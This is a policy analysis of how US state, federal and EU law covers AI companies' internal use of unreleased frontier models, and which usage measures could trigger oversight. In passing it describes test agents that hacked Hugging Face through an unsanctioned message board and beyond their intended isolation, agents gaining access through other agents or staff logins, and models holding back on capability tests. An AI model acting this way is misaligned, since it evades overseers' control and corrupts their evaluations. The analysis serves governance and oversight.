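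Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This bar is high enough that an agent that quietly made the company's next model slightly less safe might not meet it.

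Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". According to Kwon and Casper, they have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

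The attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. As far as the public knows, it injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as deception. The agents did use an unsanctioned message board, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but lawyers could still argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 53 requires public reports later than private ones. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its cybersecurity partners to use, so this limited release was probably a deployment, but lending a model to METR for testing would not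 be.

The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to the authorities. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting and monthly updates on any investigation. These protections matter more for internal use than for public products, because employees may be the only people who see a problem.

### What "extensively" could mean

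SB 53 does not define "extensively" or "internal use", which might include testing. Kwon and Casper suggest that the threshold could depend on how long or how much a company uses a model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how much it relies on the results. The number of users is another natural measure. The table applies these measures to the coding agent from the first section, which in twelve weeks went from a five-person trial to a system the company could not do without.

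| Reading of "extensively" | When the agent would qualify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many people or teams use it | Week five, with two hundred engineers | Misses a single agent with dangerous access |
| It does a large amount of work | Whenever it passes a figure that someone would have to choose | Catches harmless bulk work |
| The company has used it for a long time | Perhaps week twelve | An agent can do a lot of damage in days |
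| It connects to important systems | Week five, with write access to the main codebase | Someone has to decide which systems are important |
| The company relies on its work | Week twelve | Comes after most of the risk has built up |

In ordinary English, "extensively" suggests breadth or volume. The law also puts extensive use alongside release to third parties, which suggests use on a comparable scale, well beyond a trial by five engineers. But the framework also has to address models that circumvent oversight, and that risk depends more on what a model can access than on how widely or how much it is used. I expect a court would start with breadth and volume, but a reading based on access would fit that risk better.

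The word "decision" is also a problem, because the law assumes that a developer decides to begin extensive use, as it decides to release a product. Nobody at the coding agent's company made such a decision. A careful developer could fix this in its framework by requiring a review, for example, before more than 50 people get access or before an agent can edit training code. Another developer could wait to require one until the whole company used the model, and both might comply.

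This ambiguity matters less for the largest developers. OpenAI's research agents, for example, already run for far more hours than its staff work, which counts as extensive use under almost any definition. The definition matters most in a new model's first weeks, when a review could still change how the company uses the model.

A court could settle the meaning in an enforcement case. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may not do so, because it relies on older, more general laws.

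### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the duties it imposes have not yet begun.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and the same undefined phrase, "extensively internally". It also requires summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, unless the state agrees to a different schedule. California lets developers set a different schedule themselves.

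New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement lists the company's name, offices, major owners and contacts, so officials will know whom to ask about internal use, but it does not list the company's models. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

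Developers must report a critical incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The starting point can matter more than the deadline. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a 72-hour deadline from that discovery would have expired on 23 July. But its on-call staff had traced an alert to the agents' message board on 27 June. If what they learned then had been enough to start the 72 hours, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began to peak. It may well not have been enough, since an unauthorised message board alone might not meet the definition of a critical incident.

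A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay its costs. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

The office can also consider additional reporting requirements and write rules to implement the law, so it could try to define "extensively" without waiting for a court or a new statute. The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid it by keeping all work on an internal model out of the state. Kwon and Casper also note that New York lacks California's whistleblower protections.

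### The ageing compute threshold

Both states use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most capable models, but some of those models already fall below it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

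The capability that a fixed compute threshold was meant to identify falls further below it over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53, with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations by December 2026 and about 2 × 10^24 a year later.

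Both laws partly compensate by adding any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the total for the original run. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, then releases the model. Its total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If the company then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to train a staff-only version on its own code, that version reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model, so the laws would cover it but not the released model.

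If Kaplan's figures cover only the original training runs, some of those models may already be above the threshold. If they cover all training up to release, the models were below it at release, but further internal training could push them over. In either case, a new model trained from scratch starts at zero. The definition does not mention computation older models used to write the new model's training data or design its experiments, so it leaves out much of what makes internal AI R&D valuable.

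Kaplan's statement probably doesn't exempt Anthropic from these laws. A company needs only one frontier model to be a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that some Claude models were above the threshold. But the summaries cover only the internal use of frontier models, so a highly capable model below 10^26 could do any amount of internal work without appearing in them. Outsiders would also struggle to check which models qualify, given how far off the public estimates were.

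### How an unreleased model can fall under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the most detailed analysis, concludes that the Act probably covers most internal deployment but that the question is still open. The argument depends on the difference between a general-purpose model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to do work.

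The EU AI Act applies to an AI system when a developer puts it "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If an American company gives its unreleased coding agent to engineers in a European office, it has arguably put the agent into service there. The Act also applies when a company runs a system abroad and someone uses its output in the EU, such as research results shared with European staff.

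Many of the Act's most important duties for frontier AI apply only to models "placed on the market". Under recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market, even without a sale, once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The unreleased model inside the coding agent would therefore count.

The same recital makes an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not "essential" for providing a product or service to others. A model that tidies up meeting notes would probably qualify. The coding agent is harder to classify. In week three, the company could say it would have fixed the bugs in its products without the agent. By week twelve, when its work would stall without the agent, that argument would be much less convincing. Applying "essential"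 therefore requires judging how much the company relies on the model, as applying "extensively" does in California.

Relying on a recital also weakens the argument. Under EU case law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this as a structural loophole for unreleased models.

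Pistillo has two good replies. First, the European Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. Second, if the Act left out internal general-purpose models, it would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones. Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

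### The research exemption

The Act exempts AI that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Developers could argue that AI R&D qualifies. Pistillo disagrees, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until someone puts the resulting system into service. On this reading, a model that a lab trains to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but an agent that makes the next commercial model cheaper to train would not.

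To find the boundary between scientific and product-oriented research, Pistillo looks at EU chemicals law, which also separates the two. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo suggests that scale and purpose might also help to interpret the AI exemption.

The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Scientific research can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and EU data protection law defines it broadly, without mentioning scale. Purpose is also hard to determine, since a method that begins as basic research may end up in the next product. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, so a regulator would still have to set a threshold in agent-hours or operations.

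The Act separately exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model or system into service or places it on the market. Pistillo reads this exemption as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. The coding agent would be exempt in week one, when engineers tested it on old bugs, and could fall under the Act in week three, when they began merging its fixes.

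### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice explains how developers that sign it can meet the Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of that risk. Signatories must assess risks over a model's whole life, including development before release, and should not continue developing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable.

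The Code comes closer than the American laws to measuring internal use. Changes in a model's training compute, inference compute or access to tools can require a new assessment. Signatories must also submit a Model Report describing how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has more tools or inference compute.

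However, the Code does not set an amount of inference compute that would require an update. Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk and judge whether a change has "materially undermined" their earlier safety case. A company that added one tool a week could treat each addition as minor.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office would receive a Model Report on a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper say the office would mostly see the company's general safety framework, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, as recital 97 suggests, the report should be due then too.

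### The first EU enforcement test

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

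The evaluation unit has 36 staff, which is few for such large powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Huxiu reports that the first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, so the unit has about one staff member per company.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The office asked about external evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

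The companies' best defence may be that these were tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers of covered models to manage systemic risks throughout development, even before release.

Two models involved in the same attack could have different legal positions because of what the company did with them afterwards. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the duties that come with release might extend back to its testing. The prototype that played the largest part in the attack on Hugging Face never reached the market, so the Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI had put it into service internally.

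The duty to report incidents may apply just as unevenly. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents.

### Federal measures that begin at release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from anyone developing advanced AI for interstate or foreign commerce, which could include a company building a model only for its own research. The bill would also ban deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not cover purely internal use.

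Suppose a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, refused to take part in the programme and used the model internally for three years. Kwon and Casper conclude that it would arguably be breaking the law, but the ban on deployment would never affect it. Defining "deploy" to include internal use would close that gap, but the ban could then stop a company's research as well as its releases.

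The executive order of June 2026 also covers release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly avoided a licensing requirement. Even so, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

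Even the full 30 days would leave much internal use uncovered. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it, so the government's access would have begun on about the twelfth day. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, so access would have begun after about five months. If a company never plans to release a model, the 30-day period would never start.

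### Three gaps, and the quarterly summaries

Kwon and Casper compared the state laws, the federal bill and the EU rules in January 2026 and found three gaps in all of them. The first is unclear scope. For example, "extensively" is undefined, and the federal bill gives "deploy" a narrow meaning. Lawmakers can reduce this gap with better definitions, and New York's office may be able to do so without lawmakers.

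The second gap is that the laws require checks at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Under the state laws, each company's framework defines how much a model must change before the company has to make a new disclosure. A quarterly summary limits how long changes can go unreported, but three months is a long time in this field. If OpenAI's summaries had been due at the end of June and September, the first one to cover the mid-July attack on Hugging Face would have come more than two months after it.

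The third gap is that regulators know much less than developers. An official may have to show that the law covers an internal model before demanding details about it, and only the company has the facts needed to show that. New York's register helps by identifying the companies, but officials will still have to find out about each model.

The summaries are supposed to supply some of that information. A company that has reported every three months since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would have sent California at least three by now. But the law keeps the summaries out of public records. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the summaries with what later became public. The summaries also don't have to include the number of people or agents who used the model, so two companies with very different levels of internal use could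 send similar documents.

New York will publish an annual report from January 2028. The report must include anonymised information about critical incidents and may include anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, but it does not have to describe the summaries. The office could make a more immediate improvement by using its rulemaking power to request usage figures with each summary. Officials could then at least see how quickly internal use was growing before anyone agreed on what "extensively" means.

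## Choosing what to measure

New York's office will have to decide which usage figures to ask for, and anyone drafting a trigger faces the same choice. A developer could measure its staff numbers, the hours its AI agents work, the computation it uses, its models' permissions or their test scores. The choice would affect which companies a threshold covers and when.

### Four tests

A higher score on a measure should usually mean that serious harm is more likely or would be more severe, and the most dangerous uses should not receive the lowest scores.

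The company should be able to calculate the measure from records it already keeps, such as computing budgets and access logs. This saves work and makes the figures more trustworthy, because falsifying these records would also mislead the company's own finance and security staff.

The measure should be hard to game, so that the easiest way to lower the number is to lower the risk. The 5 percent limit on compounding pharmacies was easy to game, because a pharmacy could meet it by buying a drugstore without lowering its risk.

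A measure should also reach its threshold early enough for someone to prevent harm, which is difficult to achieve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and the consequences, but warns that many of them only record automation that has already happened.

The candidates need exact definitions before anyone can test them.

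| Measure | Definition | Where the records are |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | Number of different people, including contractors, able to use the model during a month | Login systems |
| Agent-hours | Running time of every copy of every agent, added together | Computing cluster logs |
| Inference compute | Arithmetic operations spent running models for internal purposes | Cluster logs and budgets, and sometimes a cloud provider |
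| Internal share | I/(I+E), where I is internal inference compute and E is external | Cluster logs and customer billing |
| Access rights | The systems a model can read, change or operate, and the human approval each action needs | Permission settings kept by security and engineering teams |
| AI's share of AI R&D | Fraction of research tasks that AI does at a stated level of independence | Code repositories and staff surveys |
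| Length of internal use | Days since someone first used the model's output in real work | Deployment logs |
| Measured capability | Score on a named test, with stated tools and computing budget | The evaluation team |

### Counting people and days

The number of staff with access is easy to collect but is a poor measure of risk. If a company gives all 3,000 of its employees a chatbot for drafting emails, the number rises sharply but the risk hardly changes. A researcher who runs 500 agents overnight still counts as only one person. The number could even fall as risk rises, because a company that automates its research may need fewer researchers.

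A count of the people with access to a model is more useful when the company splits it by type of access. Delaney and colleagues want separate counts of the employees and contractors who can query a model, retrain it or reach its weights, and of those who can use versions with weaker safety filters. Suppose 3,000 people can query a model and 12 of them can also copy its weights. If the 12 became 60, a foreign intelligence service seeking the weights would have five times as many people to recruit or blackmail, but the total would still be 3,000.

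Length of internal use has a similar problem. A threshold of 90 days would catch an old model that sorts bug reports and miss a new agent in its first week, when staff know least about how it behaves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers asking companies how long each internal deployment has run, but gives this a lower priority than what the models do, how independently they work and how the company monitors them. A time limit is still a good backstop, because it guarantees a review even if nobody notices a change.

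### Counting hours and computation

Agent-hours and inference compute both measure volume, but they can give different results. An agent that starts a training run and waits ten hours for it to finish adds ten agent-hours but uses almost no inference compute. If the company buys chips that run the model three times as fast, the same work takes a third of the agent-hours and about the same amount of inference compute. If it switches to a smaller model that does the job equally well at the same speed, agent-hours stay the same and inference compute falls.

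A drafter who chooses to measure compute should not reuse the 10^26 figure from the training thresholds. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A hypothetical agent with 100 billion active parameters that processes a million tokens an hour would therefore use 2 × 10^17 operations an hour. A research organisation of 1,000 people, running such agents at OpenAI's August ratio, would need about 80 years to reach 10^26 operations.

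For both units, the main false alarm is harmless bulk work and the main miss is a lone agent with dangerous access.

Developers already have good records of their internal AI use. Chan and colleagues expect that frontier companies track their computation closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. They think the hard part is sorting it by purpose, and suggest software that labels each job as it enters the cluster. OpenAI has published its agents' hours, and Anthropic (2025) analysed internal usage data from its coding tool, Claude Code, alongside a survey of 132 engineers and researchers.

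Inference compute is also some evidence of capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that thresholds based on training would become less useful as developers improved their models by letting them reason for longer, and proposed monitoring inference compute among other inputs. But a developer could use the same total on a thousand easy tasks or on one hard task. A rule could require developers to report the largest amount used on any single task as well as the total.

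Outsiders can check a developer's computing capacity more easily than how it is used, since data centres need large numbers of scarce chips and a lot of power. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set thresholds for both data centres and models. But outsiders cannot tell from capacity whether the machines were serving customers or staff, so it is better as a check on a developer's figures than as a trigger for oversight.

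### The internal share of inference

The internal share, I/(I+E), is attractive because it separates automation from ordinary growth. It stays the same if a company's internal and external use both double, but rises if the company uses more of its computation for its own research.

Internal use as a share of total use is a weak trigger because it also depends on how much external use a developer has. A developer with 5 units of internal use and 95 of external use has a share of 5 percent. If it launches a free product that doubles its external use, the share falls to 2.6 percent, although its internal use has not changed. A start-up with no customers has a share of 100 percent from its first query, even if it uses a fiftieth as much computation internally as the larger developer. Such start-ups would be the main false alarms. The trigger would mainly miss developers whose internal and external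 use grow together, because their share stays the same.

The choice of unit can also change the answer. Charnock and colleagues would let companies use operations, chip-hours or tokens to report a related figure, the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models. Suppose a developer's staff process 1 trillion tokens with a large model while its customers process 9 trillion with a model a tenth of the size. The internal share is 10 percent of tokens but about 53 percent of operations. If a law didn't specify the unit, each company could report the lower figure.

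The ratio is more useful for tracking one company over time. A share that climbed from 5 to 30 percent in a year would be a good reason to ask what the computation was for.

### What a model can reach

An agent's access rights indicate risk better than its hours of use. An agent that can start training runs, copy model weights or change the security systems that monitor it can do serious damage in an afternoon. Companies also grant access before the agent uses it, so a duty triggered by granting access would apply before most of the harm occurs.

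Developers probably have the records. In a report based mainly on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes tiered access, model permissions and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) among common safeguards. Chan and colleagues point out that a company using agents for research already has to decide what the agents may do, so it would only need to write those decisions down.

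Write access to production code is the weakest basis for a trigger. AI already writes most new code at several leading developers, so a trigger based on it would apply to almost all of them at once, even where agents only fix typos under human review. Such cases would be the main source of false alarms. Access to training runs, model weights and security systems is a better basis because fewer agents need it.

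The main gap in a list of an agent's permissions is access that nobody granted. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so their permissions would have shown no route to the internet. Practice can also differ from policy, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. An agent without permission to start a training run might ask another agent that has it, or use an employee's login. A rule should therefore cover everything an agent can reach, including through other agents and people's accounts, and require the company to test whether its barriers work.

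### How much of the research AI does

AI's share of AI R&D is the measure closest to what many people worry about, which is AI building its successors with little human involvement. But it has no agreed unit. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its R&D work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic would therefore exceed a 50 percent threshold if it counted all the work Claude collaborates on, but not if it counted only the work Claude leads.

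Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that month that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

Code is easier to count than research, but the result depends on the unit counted. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from prominent AI organisations and found traceable AI involvement in an average of 16.8 percent of proposed changes in the second quarter of 2026, up from 3.0 percent two quarters earlier. Those changes contained 22.5 percent of the lines of code. The researchers left out organisations whose tools or policies hid AI's involvement, and a developer that wanted a low figure could adopt the same practices.

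If the measure is the share of work done by AI, the main false alarm is a company whose AI does much of the routine work while people make every important decision. The measure is most likely to miss an important change when automation is nearly complete. Chan and colleagues describe research in which AI has automated everything except one human task, such as setting the overall direction. If that task makes up 2 percent of the work, automating it raises the share only from 98 to 100 percent but could greatly speed up progress.

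As a substitute, accountants could supply the percentage of R&D spending that goes on computing, but this can rise without any further automation. For example, a company that spends $7 billion of its $10 billion research budget on computing would raise the percentage from 70 to 80 by adding a $5 billion training run.

### Measured capability

Capability is the only measure on the list that a developer can take before any internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying the model widely to staff, and it could also run capability tests in such a period.

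Companies' policies already set capability thresholds for AI R&D. Anthropic's is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's "High" level is a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. These thresholds describe the danger well, but outsiders can't use them as a repeatable test. Public benchmarks are easier to repeat, but a threshold on a benchmark can't distinguish between models once several have reached the top score. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all of Anthropic's cyberattack tests.

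A trigger based on capability tests raises false alarms mainly when a capable model is locked in a sealed environment. It misses models mainly when they score below their real ability. A model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back, or its developer may test it with fewer tools and less computation than staff later give it. A rule can address the difference in conditions by requiring developers to test models as they are actually used and letting an outside evaluator repeat some of the tests. Nobody yet has a reliable remedy for a model that holds back.

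### Function or quantity

These measures include both kinds of criteria that Kwon and Casper compare. They describe a trade-off in which criteria based on function fit the risk but rely on self-reports, while mechanical criteria are easier to check but may not track the risk. They also see a further advantage in mechanical limits, which cap how much a company can use a system before meeting its security duties.

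Some researchers doubt that any precise red line can work. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway AI progress.

Careful drafting can reduce this trade-off by replacing judgments about function with facts that a company's systems record. People could disagree about whether an agent "has access to sensitive infrastructure", but the permission settings show whether it "can start a training run without a person's approval". Records can also provide evidence of reliance. For example, if a company keeps engineers on call at night to restore an agent after a failure, it would be hard to argue that the agent is only a trial.

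Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. If a tenth of projects would fail, a pilot of 22 audits would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time to bring the auditors in and set up their access. But these audits require auditors who are already inside the company, so a different measure is needed to trigger their entry.

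### Gaming through labels and company structure

Suppose a rule applies once a single model has worked 50,000 agent-hours in a month, and a developer's agents work 90,000. The developer labels 30,000 of those hours as testing. A sister company buys access and runs 25,000 of them on the developer's behalf. The developer splits the remaining 35,000 evenly between two variants of the model. The highest figure it reports is then 17,500, even though its agents have done the same work.

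Regulators should define testing by what happens to the output, to keep developers from excluding operational use by calling it testing. If staff merge an agent's code, train another model on its data or base a research decision on its results, those hours are operational, whatever the project is called. Developers should still report genuine testing as a separate total, so that a regulator can see any sudden increase.

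A rule that counts all variants of a model together has to define which models belong to the same family. The definition should include both models that share weights and models trained on an older model's outputs, because a test based only on shared weights would miss the second kind. The risk assessment can cover fewer models than the count. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer assess only the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why its conclusions hold for the others.

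Whether work by affiliates and contractors counts toward a trigger should depend on who controls it and who benefits from it. California and New York already add affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large enough for their main duties to apply. A trigger could add affiliates' hours in the same way, and also include work that any outside firm does to build or improve the developer's models. A test based only on ownership would miss a research venture that two developers own equally.

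Defining internal deployment as use only by the developer also creates a loophole, because a company could give one friendly customer access and argue that the model no longer qualifies. Charnock and colleagues avoid this by counting a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged" work, such as AI R&D, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. This definition is better for most purposes, but it leaves out some sensitive internal uses, including confidential business planning and the analysis of users' personal data.

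An agent that directs 100 copies of itself should count as 101 agents, or developers will report only the one in charge. Measuring use over any 30 consecutive days is safer than measuring it by calendar month, because a developer could otherwise run 49,000 hours in the last week of March and another 49,000 in the first week of April. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging compute over the month before a report is published, but a company could then time its report to follow a month of low use.

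No list of fixes will be complete. A general clause could require regulators to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to stay under the threshold, but regulators would have to prove that purpose. False labels also need a penalty. Kwon and Casper suggest personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal systems can do or how the company uses them. They regard whistleblowers as perhaps the only reliable source of evidence.

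### What developers could report now

Two sets of proposals from April 2026 describe what a developer could report without a new law. The guide by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) covers the threats of a model misbehaving on its own and an employee misusing one. It sorts the evidence for each threat by means, motive and opportunity.

| | Model misbehaves | Employee misuses a model |
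|---|---|---|
| Means | Capability tests, contribution to real research, ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched, cases of cheating in training | Background checks, security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, attempts to defeat the safeguards | Number of people at each level of access, logging |

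The guide also covers when to report. A system is in scope if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. If a change to such a system undermines the developer's safety case (its evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe), an update is due within 14 days. A report is also due every three months, to catch small changes that add up.

The scope test's examples of a riskier system leave out wider access, and this gap matters for a trigger. The examples are a system that is more capable, has weaker safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The guide also treats adding a single tool to an already assessed system as a minor change, but that tool might let the system start training runs. A trigger based on access rights would catch that change on the day the company made it.

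Charnock and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference, list questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They would have companies answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. For a company that can't answer everything, they put four first:

1. What worrying behaviour does it watch for, and how will it respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
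3. What safeguards do the internal models have?
4. What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last question requires a number, and none covers how much a company uses its models. A regulator could learn a good deal from the answers about a company's precautions, but not whether its internal use had doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prioritize confidential reports that would fill part of this gap. The reports would cover how companies divide their computation, how much of their research spending goes on it, how far AI shapes high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.

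Confidentiality protects trade secrets, and it might also keep rivals from hurrying to match a company that has moved much of its computing to internal research. But it makes the figures harder for outsiders to check. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that others can hold against them. This seems optimistic for usage figures, which those frameworks need not contain. Outside access is a stronger check. As a precedent, Charnock and colleagues cite a risk report that METR published in May 2026, for which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine the strongest models they were using internally.

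### Which measures can work alone

No measure passes all four tests.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Existing records | Hard to game | Early enough | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Insider risk, split by type of access |
| Agent-hours or inference compute | Partly | Yes | Partly, with family-wide counts | Partly | Trigger for reports |
| Internal share | Poorly | Yes | No | No | Trend within one company |
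| Access rights | Well | Yes | Partly | Yes | Trigger for notice |
| AI's share of AI R&D | Partly | Partly | No | No | Background for other figures |
| Length of internal use | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Backstop |
| Measured capability | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Deciding which models a rule covers |

Access rights alone can trigger a light duty, such as giving notice, for a short list of systems. Volume alone can trigger a report, since a false alarm then places little burden on the company. Measured capability can determine which models deserve attention, but a heavier duty should also depend on what the model can access. The other measures are too weak to trigger anything alone, except that a time limit can guarantee an occasional review.

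How a rule combines measures matters as much as which measures it uses. Suppose two measures each miss 20 percent of dangerous uses and each raise a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. If either measure can trigger oversight, the rule misses only 4 percent of dangerous uses but raises false alarms for 19 percent of harmless ones. If oversight requires both, false alarms fall to 1 percent but misses rise to 36 percent. Triggering on either measure therefore suits notices and reports, where a false alarm does little harm. For prior approval, where a false alarm stops work, it is better to require both, provided that a lighter duty still covers the dangerous uses this misses.

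Errors in different measures will often be related, because one false label can distort several measures at once. Calling a project "testing", for example, could remove it from the agent-hours, the internal share and the length of use. A combination of measures is stronger when the figures come from different records, such as permissions from the security team and computation from the finance team, because an auditor can compare them. The auditor could then notice an agent that has permission to start training runs but no recorded hours.

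## Triggers based on waiting periods, public release or research compute

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI R&D. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, pointed out that the request was general enough to cover many different policies. More concrete proposals followed over the next five months. Most of them set limits that run from a date, such as the end of training, or that apply to the computation used for research, rather than limits based on how extensively a company uses a model.

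Some of these rules would bring an outside reviewer into the company, but others would only slow the use of new models, so a company could comply without any outsider examining the models.

### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions and responds to them for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress.

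A company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or deploying it internally. The duty starts with the first internal use, so nobody has to define "extensively". But someone still has to decide when internal deployment begins, which was unclear for the coding agent in the first section.

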